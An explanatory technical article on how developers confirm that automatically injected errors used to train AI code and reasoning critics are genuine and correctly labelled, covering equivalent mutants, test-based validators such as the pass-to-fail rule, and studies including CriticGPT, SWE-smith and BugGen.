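# Confirming that automatically injected errors are genuine and correctly labelled

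## Critics, injected errors and the labels they carry

In machine learning, a critic is a model trained to find and describe faults in a piece of work, usually another model's. It takes in a task and an attempt at it, such as a programming request and the code written in reply, and returns comments on what is wrong with the attempt. Training a critic requires examples of faulty work with a true account of each fault. Developers often make these examples by taking work they presume to be correct, called the original, and changing it on purpose to make it wrong. The change is called an injected error. In the training data, the changed work has a label that records that it is wrong, as well as where, how and why.

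When a program or a language model makes the change, developers can produce thousands of these examples, but some of the labels will be false. The edit may leave the work correct, the description may not match the edit, or the work may contain another fault that the label omits. Training on a false label rewards the critic for reporting a nonexistent fault or penalises it for reporting a real one.

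### Why people want critics

Chat assistants are typically trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell good responses from bad ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to do this. Their OpenAI paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, introduced the critic CriticGPT.

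Human review is slow. The contractors in that work, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about fifty minutes to review one answer, though the answers averaged fewer than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mathematics took even longer in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where grading 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems step by step required more than 500 hours of human work, or about two and a half hours per solution. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer that by October 2025 was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day. At fifty minutes each, people would need over 80,000 hours to review one day's requests.

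*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the direct predecessor of CriticGPT, trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The researchers noted that people might simply be accepting bad critiques, since a misleading critique of a good summary looks much like a valid critique of a poor one. So they asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, along with the critique that would expose it. Other readers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help, against 27% without. The planted flaws were used here for measurement, whereas in CriticGPT they became the main source of training data.

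### Why natural errors are awkward training data

Developers often train critics on planted errors, for several reasons, even though models make many mistakes naturally and training on those would avoid the question of whether a planted error is real.

A natural error has to be found before it can be labelled, so a collection of known natural errors consists mostly of errors that people can already see. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic over ChatGPT training data that a human annotator had rated "flawless". Where the critic raised a problem, contractors re-examined the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second annotators re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues faced the same limit because their test set held only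 issues that people had identified, so it could not settle whether the reviewer's new findings were correct.

Natural errors can also be rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found few clear violations in naturally generated transcripts, so it added synthetic ones to develop its scanners for faulty test runs. Rarity depends heavily on the task, though. In the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues graded, 780 of 1,860 steps were wrong. Errors are plentiful on problems that hard, but the expert labour needed to label them is scarce.

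People disagree about natural errors, and more so as the question gets more specific. In a pilot study for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had six annotators independently mark 18 model-written physics solutions. Pairwise agreement was 0.859 on whether a solution contained an error but only 0.434 on which step contained the first one, or 0.643 when answers one step apart counted as agreement. The researchers also tried to record the type of error, but dropped the question after the answers clustered in two categories.

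Translation shows the same pattern. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how much the stretches of text that independent human annotators marked as errors overlapped. The F1 score was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on which passages contained no error was only 0.10, partly because the passages were long and people differ over what counts as a minor flaw.

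Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged human code review comments too noisy to learn from. In *Sphinx*, they had a model write its own version of a code change, compared it with the version the project had accepted, and turned the differences into review comments. These comments are cleaner, but the model's version can differ from the accepted one without being faulty, so a comment may flag code that has nothing wrong with it.

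### Tampering: how CriticGPT got its errors

McAleese and colleagues called their procedure tampering. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had just caught it in code review. To keep the bugs difficult, contractors had to check that a critic missed each new bug in at least one of three samples. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it reports that collecting bugs this way made them noticeably subtler. The team replaced the critic twice during the project. Keeping only errors that a critic misses also affects what share of them are false.

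The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three written by models and one "gold" critique assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique on a seven-point scale for whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to score well with the reward model. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) justifies this approach on the grounds that whoever planted the bug can easily tell whether a critique has caught it.

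Raters agreed more when they had a planted bug to refer to. They agreed more on whether a critique caught that bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained an invented problem. When two contractors chose between two critiques of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code, with no reference bug, they often disagreed. They agreed markedly more on tampered code that came with a bug description. The description probably explains much of this improvement, because the improvement was large and agreement was high on the one question that refers directly to the planted bug. Severity may explain some of it, since the planted bugs were more severe on average than the ones people had found in ordinary code, and severe bugs may be easier to agree about.

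The team also trained critics without any tampered code, and these "severely under-performed" on both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4 graded them using the questions that contractors had answered elsewhere, and no humans evaluated them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower agreement among raters produced a worse reward model. Tampered code also made up about three fifths of the answer text in the training set, so having less data may explain some of the drop.

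Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on naturally occurring bugs, so its training on planted bugs carried over to natural ones. However, CriticGPT also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were uncommon among the planted bugs. The researchers listed the mismatch between planted and natural errors as a key limitation. For future work, they proposed training models to insert the errors, which might produce errors closer to a model's usual mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment.

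### What changes when no person makes the edit

Others have since taken up the suggestion, though not always to train critics. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a single model alternates between planting bugs in a software repository and repairing them. *SPC* (2025) trains a "sneaky generator" to write wrong reasoning steps that a critic must catch. For the benchmark *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted errors into scientific papers, and the model that inserted an error also assigned its category. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) derives its error types, such as confusing "and" with "or", from symbolic rule templates instead of a language model, and trains a step checker on 20,000 examples.

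The contractor read the code, chose a change because of what it would break, and wrote down the reason. Contractors could be mistaken, and they tended to overrate their own critiques compared with independent raters, but someone who understood the edit believed that it was a bug and that the description was correct. Without the contractor, no person has made either judgment. A program that swaps one operator for another applies its rule whether or not the swap matters in that place. A language model can at least reason about the effect, but its edit and description come from the same reading of the work. If that reading is wrong, both will be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

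### Five claims in one label

Suppose a function should return the average mark of the students who sat an exam. The original drops the absent students, adds up the remaining marks and divides by how many there are. A language model changes the last line so that it divides by one fewer, and writes a label: the code is wrong, in the last line, because of an off-by-one error that makes the average too high. The label makes or takes for granted five claims:

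1. The original was correct.
2. The edit made it wrong.
3. The fault is where the label puts it.
4. The type and the explanation are right.
5. Nothing else is wrong with the changed work.

All five more or less hold in this case, though the code now divides by zero when there is only one student, which a careful reviewer would have mentioned. But any of them can fail while others hold.

If the original code counted absent students as zeros, it was already wrong, but a dataset that pairs originals with broken versions would still present it to the critic as correct. Benchmark answers that are presumed correct can also be wrong: Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or unphysical. Anyone who selects "correct" solutions by comparing them with such answers would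 accept solutions that reach the same wrong answers.

An edit that only changes the order in which the function adds the marks would leave the function correct. In program testing, such a harmless edit is called an equivalent mutant.

A program can locate an edit by comparing the two versions and listing the lines that differ, but the fault may lie on a different line. For instance, an edit may change what a variable stands for while a later line still relies on the old meaning. A model that writes its own label can also give the wrong line.

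A label's explanation can be false even when the work is wrong and the label identifies the right line. In the exam example, a label might claim that the code ignores the last student's mark, when the total still includes it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests whether this matters for solutions already known to be invalid. The researchers trained a model to validate proposed errors, once with an audit of each proposed error in the training data and once relying only on the solution's invalidity. With false negatives held at 5%, the audit raised the share of negative cases that the model got right from 84.8% to 89.6% on one test set, and by 2.3 and 0.6 percentage points on two others. The smallest gain is within the noise, but all three point the same way, and the experiment isolates the effect of checking whether a particular complaint is true when the solution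 is already known to be wrong.

Explanations and categories can also be very good. *FormalRx* (2026), which deals with faulty translations of mathematics into formal language, reports that people checked 200 synthetic errors and found 196 in the correct category, with most of the other four on the border between neighbouring categories.

The remaining claim is that nothing else is wrong. Suppose the model also rounded every mark down while rewriting the function and didn't mention it. A critic that reports the rounding is right, but an automatic scoring rule that relies on the label will record a false alarm. CriticGPT's contractors had some protection against this because their form had a separate question about severe problems other than the planted bug. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers verified by hand that each of 42 altered reasoning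 traces contained exactly one intended error, which would not be feasible for a training set of many thousands.

### Four families of validator

Developers who can't check every label by hand use a validator, a procedure that accepts or rejects each injected error before training. For code, the validator usually runs tests. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) counts a planted bug as valid only if the program still runs and fails at least one test. For reasoning that ends in a checkable answer, a model can finish the solution several times from the original step and from the altered one. *SPC* keeps the pair if the original step leads to success at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. Logic solvers and proof assistants, programs that check whether a conclusion follows by formal rules, can test single steps once someone has translated them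 into formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary prose. Where none of these methods applies, developers ask a language model to judge the error or its label. In *FormalRx*, a model checks the category given to each synthetic error and corrects it if necessary.

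## When a change is an error and when it is harmless

An injected error is genuine if the changed work breaks a requirement on at least one input it should handle. The requirements and the permitted inputs together form the specification, which may be a formal document, a problem statement or something the developers know but never wrote down. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) similarly defines a fault as a defect that makes a program's behaviour inconsistent with what was intended.

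Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, give this a mathematical form. A specification R is a set of pairs (s, s′), where s is a state in which the program may start and s′ is a state in which it may then finish. The starting states that appear in R make up its domain, dom(R). A run from s to s′ passes if

s ∈ dom(R) ⇒ (s, s′) ∈ R.

When s is outside dom(R), the run passes whatever the program does, because the specification doesn't cover that input. A program's competence domain is the set of starting states in dom(R) from which it does what R requires. For a correct program, this is all of dom(R), so an edit to a correct program is a genuine error exactly when it shrinks the competence domain. Any input that the edit removes from the competence domain is a witness, a concrete case on which the edited program fails.

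A wrong program can still have a large competence domain, meaning that it gives correct results on many inputs. In one example, a program should add up the entries a[1] to a[N] of a list but adds up a[0] to a[N−1]. It gives the right total whenever a[0] equals a[N], which is true of infinitely many lists. A few correct outputs are therefore weak evidence that an edit did no damage.

A changed work can also behave differently from the original without containing an error. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) gives two functions that return the smallest of three numbers. One compares the numbers, and the other sorts them and takes the first. The functions can disagree on a list of four numbers, but the specification covers only lists of three, so both are correct. The researchers also made random edits to a short sorting program and reviewed 35 of the edited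 versions that its tests had not caught. All 35 still met the specification, though at least 29 ran differently from the original. Twelve printed different whitespace, ten changed internal variables to no effect, and six did extra computation.

*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a tool began showing Google's developers small artificial faults during code review, the developers at first classified 85% of them as unproductive. A change was unproductive if it had no effect or if a test for it would not be worth having. An example is lowering the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 to 16. A test could detect the difference, but it would check the current implementation rather than the specification.

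### A loop that may or may not be broken

Suppose a function adds up the first n prices in a list. It starts a counter i at 0 and, while `i < n`, adds price number i to the total and increases i by 1. An error generator changes the condition to `i != n`, so the loop continues until i equals n.

If n is 3, both conditions hold for i = 0, 1 and 2 and fail at 3. If n is 0, both fail immediately. The counter goes up by 1 each time, so it cannot skip n, and the two versions behave the same whenever n is a whole number from 0 upwards. If n is −1, the original skips the loop and returns 0. The edited version enters the loop, and its counter moves further from −1 with each pass until it runs past the end of the list and the program crashes.

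Whether this is a bug depends on a precondition (a condition that inputs must meet) that the function doesn't state. If every caller passes the length of a list, n is never negative and the edit is harmless. If n is the number of items ordered minus the number returned, it can be negative, and the edit is a genuine error if the function should return 0 in that case. If nobody decided what should happen when n is negative, the edit is harmless under the formula above, though a reviewer might reasonably ask for a check.

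Nica and Wotawa (2012), in *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection*, use a program with the same kind of loop. It multiplies `a` by `b` by adding `b` to a total while `i < a`. The condition that neither input is negative appears in a figure caption but not in the code. Changing `<` to `!=` is harmless under that condition, and might even be an improvement without it. In Java, whose 32-bit integers wrap round when they overflow, the edited loop would return the right product for a negative `a` after billions of additions, while the original returns 0.

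In *LLMorpheus*, Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025) describe an edit to real JavaScript that could be an error or harmless. It changed `if (!handler)` to `if (handler === undefined)`, which matters only if `handler` can be null, zero, an empty string or another value besides `undefined` that JavaScript treats as false. They wrote test code to work out the effect of edits like this one.

A critic given only the function can't determine the precondition either. Its best comment on the price loop is that the loop breaks if n can be negative. Scoring against either label could mark that comment wrong. Developers can avoid this by stating the precondition in the task or dropping the edit.

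### Equivalent mutants and why no algorithm finds them all

Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small change, and runs the tests on each one. If a test fails, it kills the mutant. A mutant that survives either reveals a gap in the tests or is an equivalent mutant, which behaves like the original on every input, so no test could kill it. If the original was correct, every equivalent mutant is a harmless edit, but not every harmless edit is an equivalent mutant, as the sorting programs with different whitespace show.

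No algorithm can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program, even if the two differ only by a tiny edit. For any program P and input x, we can write an original that runs P on x, ignores the result and then returns 0, and a mutant that returns 1 instead. If P eventually stops on x, the two return different values, but if P runs forever, neither returns anything and they are equivalent. An algorithm that could always recognise equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

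This rules out a detector that always gives the right answer, but useful partial detectors remain possible. Nica and Wotawa's method limits the number of passes through each loop, turns the original program and the mutant into equations, and uses a solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ. If the solver finds one that stays within the limit, the programs differ. If it finds none, the method raises the limit and tries again. When it reaches a maximum limit without finding a difference, it reports the mutant as equivalent. That report can be wrong, since the difference might appear only on a later pass. Likewise, one failing test can prove a difference, but passing tests cannot prove that there is none. A validator that requires a witness is therefore safer than one that accepts every edit it fails to prove harmless.

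### How often harmless edits occur

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in who or what made the edits and in whether tests had already removed some of them.

Tip and colleagues' tool, LLMorpheus, blanks out a piece of code and prompts a language model for a buggy replacement. Two of the researchers examined up to 50 surviving mutants from each of 13 JavaScript packages, and did the same for StrykerJS, a standard tool that makes changes by fixed rules. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, which uses a language model to write privacy bugs into Android code. The researchers analysed a sample of these bugs by hand. *An Empirical Evaluation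 of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024) studies mutants that students wrote while playing Code Defenders, a game that teaches testing.

| Source of the edits | Edits counted | Equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMorpheus (language model) | 517 that survived the tests | 20% | 2% |
| StrykerJS (fixed rules) | 430 that survived the tests | 1% | 7% |
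| ACH (language model) | 381 that passed the existing tests | 36% | not reported |
| Code Defenders (students) | 18,223, killed or not | 5.75% (estimate) | not reported |

The first three rows leave out mutants the tests killed, none of which can be equivalent, so their percentages are higher than they would be for all mutants. The LLMorpheus figure also gives small packages a lot of weight. One package supplied 1,792 of the 3,155 survivors but only 50 of the 517 the researchers examined, and two of those 50 were equivalent. If each package is weighted by its number of survivors, roughly 9% of survivors are equivalent, or about 4% of all the mutants the tool made.

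Language models seem more prone than fixed rules to rewrite code without changing what it does. LLMorpheus swapped one null check for another, replaced a text function with a near-identical one, and passed extra arguments that JavaScript ignores. In ACH's sample, 93 of the 381 edits changed only comments. One added comment read "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated", but the code that runs did not change. If a developer used the model's stated intention as the label, the label would be false.

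The researchers left edits undecided when they could see what had changed but not whether the developers would mind. An example is sending a log message as a warning instead of an error. More careful analysis of the code would not settle such cases, because they depend on what the developers intended. Not all the "not equivalent" mutants are bugs either, because Tip and colleagues used that label for any change that a user of the package could observe.

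### How well detectors find them

People are not reliable at recognising equivalent mutants. When another player challenged a mutant in Code Defenders, the player who created it could either write a test to kill it or concede that it was equivalent. Players conceded 1,000 times, but 658 of those mutants were not equivalent. Straubinger and colleagues point out that some players may have conceded simply to get on with the game.

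A compiler gives a more trustworthy but narrower check. If the original and the mutant compile to identical code, they are equivalent. This check caught an estimated 16.7% of the equivalent mutants in the game, or 41.5% with an extra optimisation step.

For ACH, Foster and colleagues asked a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, whether the original and mutated versions of a class would always behave identically. When they counted unsure answers as "equivalent", its precision (the share of mutants it called equivalent that really were) was 0.79, and its recall (the share of equivalent mutants it found) was 0.47. Discarding mutants identical to the original and stripping out added comments raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. The researchers attribute these high figures to the mutants, most of which were either obviously different from the original or obviously the same, rather than to any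 great skill at judging equivalence.

A missed equivalent mutant would become a false label in critic training, whereas for Meta it only wastes computing time on trying to write a test for it. In the study, the model alone would have let through 277 mutants, of which 72 (26%) were equivalent. With the pre-processing, it would have let through 259, of which 8 (3%) were equivalent. No existing test caught these mutants, so a developer who required a failing test would have discarded all of them, and the figures matter mainly where tests are missing or weak. They may also understate the harmless share, because the study counted a mutant as different if it changed the program's internal state, even if the change never reached an output.

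Shu and colleagues compared detectors on 3,302 pairs of programs in Java and 1,088 in C. Their scores average the F1 for equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, where F1 combines precision and recall. Small code models trained on half the pairs did best on the other half, scoring 86.6% for Java and 91.6% for C. Both halves contained mutants of the same few programs, which may have inflated these scores. Models given only instructions did much worse. GPT-4 without examples scored 53.6% for Java and 19.4% for C. Most of the C pairs were equivalent, so a score that low implies that the model classified nearly all of them as different. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in early 2025 and also found a bias towards classifying heavily restructured programs as different. This bias is harmful in a validator because it causes harmless edits to be labelled as errors.

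These models are now old, and *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five recent ones on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages. Every model gave the right verdict on at least 66% of tasks. The researchers also asked for proofs that a program could check, and returned any failed steps for correction. 80% of the final proofs passed, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. A developer could use such a proof to discard a harmless edit with confidence. But every pair in the test was equivalent, so the results don't show how often the models would mistake a real bug for a harmless edit. Production code is also much messier than these languages.

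### Hard cases for the definition

Code that is slower but returns the same answers is harmless unless the specification limits time or memory. One of the 35 sorting programs had lost an optimisation, but Schulte and colleagues counted it as valid because the specification did not mention speed. In a programming contest with a two-second limit, the same edit could be a genuine error. The label should then name the time limit, because the output is still correct.

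In a proof, by contrast, each step must follow from what comes before, and the steps together must establish the conclusion. Suppose a proof that n(n + 1) is always even treats odd and even n separately, and an edit replaces this with the remark that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. The edit is harmless unless a later line refers back to the two cases. A false step is a genuine error even when the conclusion is true. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Anthropic's Opus-5.5 correctly judged two programs equivalent, but its free-form argument included the false claim that two variables always had the same values in both programs at a certain point in the loop. On the second pass, they were (0, 0) in one program and (5, 0) in the other.

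A fault in unreachable code, which no permitted input can cause to run, is harmless by the definition. This verdict can also depend on an unwritten precondition. For example, a branch that handles negative numbers is unreachable only if no caller passes one. Developers who want critics to report such faults can add a requirement about maintainability, and should then state in the label that the code would fail if it ran.

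Removing a safety margin is harder to classify. For example, an edit might raise the voltage at which a controller stops charging a battery from 90% of the battery's rating to 100%. This causes no failure if the voltage sensor is accurate, but the battery exceeds its rating if the sensor reads 5% too low. The edit is a genuine error if the permitted inputs include faulty readings, or if the margin is itself a requirement. Designers usually add margins because they expect such conditions, so a specification that covers only normal operation is probably incomplete.

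Suppose an edit changes "the measurement errors are independent" to "the measurement errors are uncorrelated". Independence is the stronger condition for measurement errors with finite variance, but the two are equivalent if the measurement errors are jointly normal. If the paper assumes joint normality, the edit only restates the assumption. Otherwise, the result may no longer follow, though it still does if the proof uses only the lack of correlation. A validator could detect the difference in meaning by comparing the two sentences, but it would have to read the proof to know whether the difference matters.

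## Checking inserted bugs by running tests

Many software projects come with a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and check the result. Programmers write these tests to catch accidental damage, but the same tests can confirm deliberate damage. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, used them to collect 50,137 bugs in 128 Python projects. Their procedure has four steps:

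1. Run the suite on the original and record which tests pass.
2. Apply the edit.
3. Run the suite again.
4. Keep the edit as a bug if at least one test that passed before now fails. Otherwise, discard it.

This is the pass-to-fail rule. Yang and colleagues call the newly failing tests "fail-to-pass" because whoever repairs the bug must make them pass again.

The rule is quick to apply. For Flask, a tool for building websites, sorting 402 candidate bugs took 14 minutes, with 267 accepted and 135 rejected. To save time, the researchers also discarded any edit that made the tests run for more than two minutes. This probably excluded some genuine errors, such as edits that cause an endless loop.

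### What a newly failing test proves

Suppose a test checks that the average-mark function returns 50 for the marks 40 and 60. After the edit that makes the function divide by one fewer, it returns 100 and the test fails. If the test always gives the same result on the same code, this failure proves that the edit changed the function's result for that input from one that passes the test to one that doesn't, so the edit can't be an equivalent mutant.

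An edit that makes a test fail is a genuine error only if the test's expectation is part of the specification. That is usually a fair assumption, since the project's developers wrote the test and keep it passing. But some tests check incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message or the Java list's initial capacity. An edit that changes one of these details would fail the test without harming anyone.

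The rule also doesn't check the description in the label. In SWE-smith, a language model writes a bug report from the edit, the code of one failing test and the output of the test run. The output contains a real symptom, which the edit alone does not, but the report can still give the wrong cause for it. Yang and colleagues also had no step to check for reports that were too vague or gave away the solution.

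### How many edits break a test

The share of candidate edits that the rule accepts is called the yield. In SWE-smith it depended heavily on how the edit was made:

| Source of the edit | Candidates | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug into a function | 31,950 | 56.0% |
| Fixed rules make random changes | 38,866 | 40.2% |
| A model writes a function afresh from its description | 11,908 | 35.0% |
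| A model undoes a real pull request | 6,934 | 33.8% |
| A program combines bugs already accepted | 10,416 | 96.9% |

The fixed rules varied most in how often they broke a test. Swapping the two branches of an if-else statement did so 49% of the time, but shuffling the order of the functions in a class did so only about 2% of the time (47 of 2,504). That order rarely matters in Python, so nearly all the shuffles were presumably harmless and it was right to reject them.

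A low yield can also mean that the tests are poor. If a share *h* of the candidates is harmless, the suite catches a share *c* of the genuine errors, and no harmless edit fails a test, then

yield = (1 − *h*) × *c*.

A yield of 50% could mean that half of the generator's edits are harmless and the tests catch all the rest, or that every edit is a bug and the tests miss half of them. Yang and colleagues name both causes, and they observed that projects with lower test coverage, where the tests run less of the code, tended to have lower yields. Of the 128 projects, 10 had yields below 25% and 27 had yields above 75%.

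Two rows of the table suggest that some changes were wrongly accepted as bugs. When a model wrote a function from scratch without being asked for a bug, 35% of its attempts broke a test. Many of these must be real bugs, but some may be reasonable alternatives that differ from the original in a detail a test happens to check. In the last row, every component had broken a test by itself, yet about 3% of the combinations broke none. Two faults can cancel out, but timeouts and failures that don't recur would have the same effect, so the rule probably makes a few errors.

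A high yield also doesn't guarantee that the bugs are useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained small models on successful repairs of each kind of bug and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Of the single-edit methods, asking a model to insert a bug had the highest yield, but training on repairs of those bugs gave the worst result, with 5.7% of issues resolved, compared with 8.6% to 9.2% for the other three kinds. The margins of error were between 1.5 and 1.8 points.

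*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared deliberate and accidental bugs in the same 128 projects. BugInstruct prompts an agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, to introduce a subtle bug. FeatAdd prompts it to add a new feature while preserving what already works, and any test that breaks is counted as a sign of an accidental bug. If no test fails, the agent keeps changing the code until one does.

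The accidental bugs were harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones. Repairs of accidental bugs were also better training data. Training on 1,200 successful ones raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.9% to 51.9%, while training on the same number of repairs of deliberate bugs left it unchanged.

But accidental bugs are much harder to label for a critic. The average FeatAdd edit touched 4.2 files and added a net 416 lines, against 1.3 files and 12 lines for BugInstruct. The failing test shows that something in those 416 lines broke old behaviour, but most of the lines may be sound, and nobody chose which ones to make faulty. Sometimes the test may simply be out of date. For example, if the feature adds an option to a command, a test that compares the command's help text word for word will fail.

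In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write bugs. Their validator accepted a bug only if the edit applied cleanly, the tests were unchanged, the suite still ran, and a previously passing test failed. The share of attempts accepted rose from 32% to 79% over 30 training steps. Part of this rise came from more edits applying cleanly (97%, up from 58%), but acceptance among those edits also rose, from 56% to 82%.

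Training penalised every rejected bug, which may have led the model to insert bugs in well-tested code as well as to produce real errors. In the training projects, the median number of tests broken by a usable bug rose from one to five.

For the untrained model, yields ranged from 0% to 91% across projects. Wolf and colleagues defined yield more strictly than Yang and colleagues, because they also required at least two of three attempts to repair the bug to run to a usable result. A project could therefore have a low yield because its tests were slow or its setup kept failing. Across three groups of projects, the overall yields were 29.8%, 15.5% and 8.9%. The researchers dropped projects with no usable bugs from the labelled data, so the remaining projects tended to be well tested and easy to run.

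### The consistency checks of Self-play SWE-RL

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* starts with less. The model that plants the bug gets a project with its dependencies installed, but nobody tells it how to run the tests or even whether there are any. It has to work this out and submit five files:

- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files
- a parser, which turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
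- the edit that inserts the bug
- a second edit that deletes or weakens tests so that they no longer catch the bug

The model that repairs the bug later sees the second edit in reverse, as a specification of what the code should do. Before that, the system checks the submission:

1. Every listed test file exists in the original project, and the list includes every file that the test-weakening edit touches.
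2. The parser reliably converts the raw output into a pass or a failure for each test.
3. On the original, the script produces more than a set number of passing tests.
4. The bug changes at least a set number of files.
5. At least a set number of tests that passed on the original now fail.
6. Some of the failing tests pass once the test-weakening edit is in place.
7. Every changed file contributes to the failure.

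The fifth check is the pass-to-fail rule, and the first three make its result trustworthy. A faulty parser, for instance, could report failures that never happened. The fourth and sixth checks concern the bug's size and whether it is hidden, not whether it is real.

The last check, which the paper calls inverse mutation testing, addresses a weakness of the pass-to-fail rule, which accepts a whole edit if one test fails, even when parts of the edit do no harm. The system first records which tests fail with the full bug in place. It then restores one file at a time, leaving the others buggy, and reruns the tests. If at least one failing test now passes, the restored file was contributing to the failure.

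Suppose `marks.py` calculates a class average and `report.py` prints it, followed by "pass" if the average is at least 50. The bug makes `marks.py` divide by one less than the number of marks and makes `report.py` require more than 50. One test gives `marks.py` the marks 40 and 60 and expects 50. Another gives `report.py` an average of 50 and expects "pass".

| State of the code | Average test | Boundary test |
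|---|---|---|
| Both files changed | fails | fails |
| Only `marks.py` restored | passes | fails |
| Only `report.py` restored | fails | passes |

Restoring either file repairs a test, so both contribute and the system accepts the bug.

Now suppose the edit to `report.py` had only rewritten `average >= 50` as `50 <= average`, which means the same thing. Only the average test would fail, and restoring `report.py` would not make it pass, so the system would reject the whole bug. With the pass-to-fail rule alone, the system would have accepted a label listing an error in each file, even though only one of the two files had an error.

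The check can also reject genuine errors. This would happen with the first version of the bug if the project had just one test, which runs both files on the marks 40 and 60 and expects "50, pass". The program prints "100, pass" with both files changed, "50, fail" with only `marks.py` restored, and "100, pass" with only `report.py` restored. The test fails each time, so neither file appears to contribute, although both are wrong.

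The check also misses harmless edits that share a file with a harmful one. A developer training a critic could restore one edited passage at a time instead, though this requires more test runs.

### Real bugs that no test catches

The pass-to-fail rule rejects any bug that the test suite doesn't catch. In *BugGen*, Jasper, Luu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in hardware. Their system used a language model to insert 1,000 mutations into five chip designs from OpenTitan, an open-source hardware project, and ran the project's own tests. On the first attempt, the tests caught 538 mutations and missed 104, and the other 358 did not compile.

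The 104 mutations that the tests missed were 10% of all the mutations, or 16% of those that compiled. They were spread very unevenly across the designs. A controller for an encryption unit accounted for 72 of them, and its tests missed 47% of its mutations that compiled. In two other designs, the tests missed none.

Jasper and colleagues treat the 104 undetected mutations as signs of gaps in the tests. The mutations are concentrated in one design, which supports this reading, but some may be harmless, like the equivalent mutants that survived the tests in LLMorpheus and ACH. The system's only evidence of harm was a failing test, so it could not show that these mutations were harmful.

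Rejecting a real bug wastes an example but doesn't create a false label, as long as the developer discards the rejected code. Critics also need examples of correct work. Using rejected edits for this would be a mistake, because every bug the tests missed would be labelled "correct", so the untouched originals are safer.

The rejections also skew the training data, because the bugs that remain are mostly in well-tested code. BugGen makes this worse by default, because it instructs the model that chooses where to put mutations to avoid regions where the tests keep missing them. Engineers can turn this off when they want to find gaps in the tests. A critic trained on such data would see few bugs in poorly tested code, where a reviewer is most useful, and might learn to overlook them, as CriticGPT did with uncommon kinds of error.

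BugGen also shows why each part of an edit is worth checking. It inserted mutations in pairs and recorded both as successful if the pair caused a test to fail, so a harmless mutation could be counted as a success if it was paired with a harmful one.

### Choosing or writing a test for one bug

One way to avoid inserting bugs into untested code is to choose the test first. *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds logging to every function in a Java project, then runs a single test and lists the functions it reaches. A coding agent inserts a bug of a specified type into this code, such as an attempt to use a missing value. The system rebuilds the project and reruns the test. If the test still passes, the agent gets the result and tries again, until the test fails or the attempts run out.

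This produced 1,300 cases in six projects for about $16,500, or roughly $13 each. The total includes variants of the same bug in rearranged code, all of which had to fail the same test. Every case therefore has a test that is known to expose its bug. However, the failure doesn't prove that the agent inserted the type of bug it was asked for, since a different mistake in the same function could make the same test fail.

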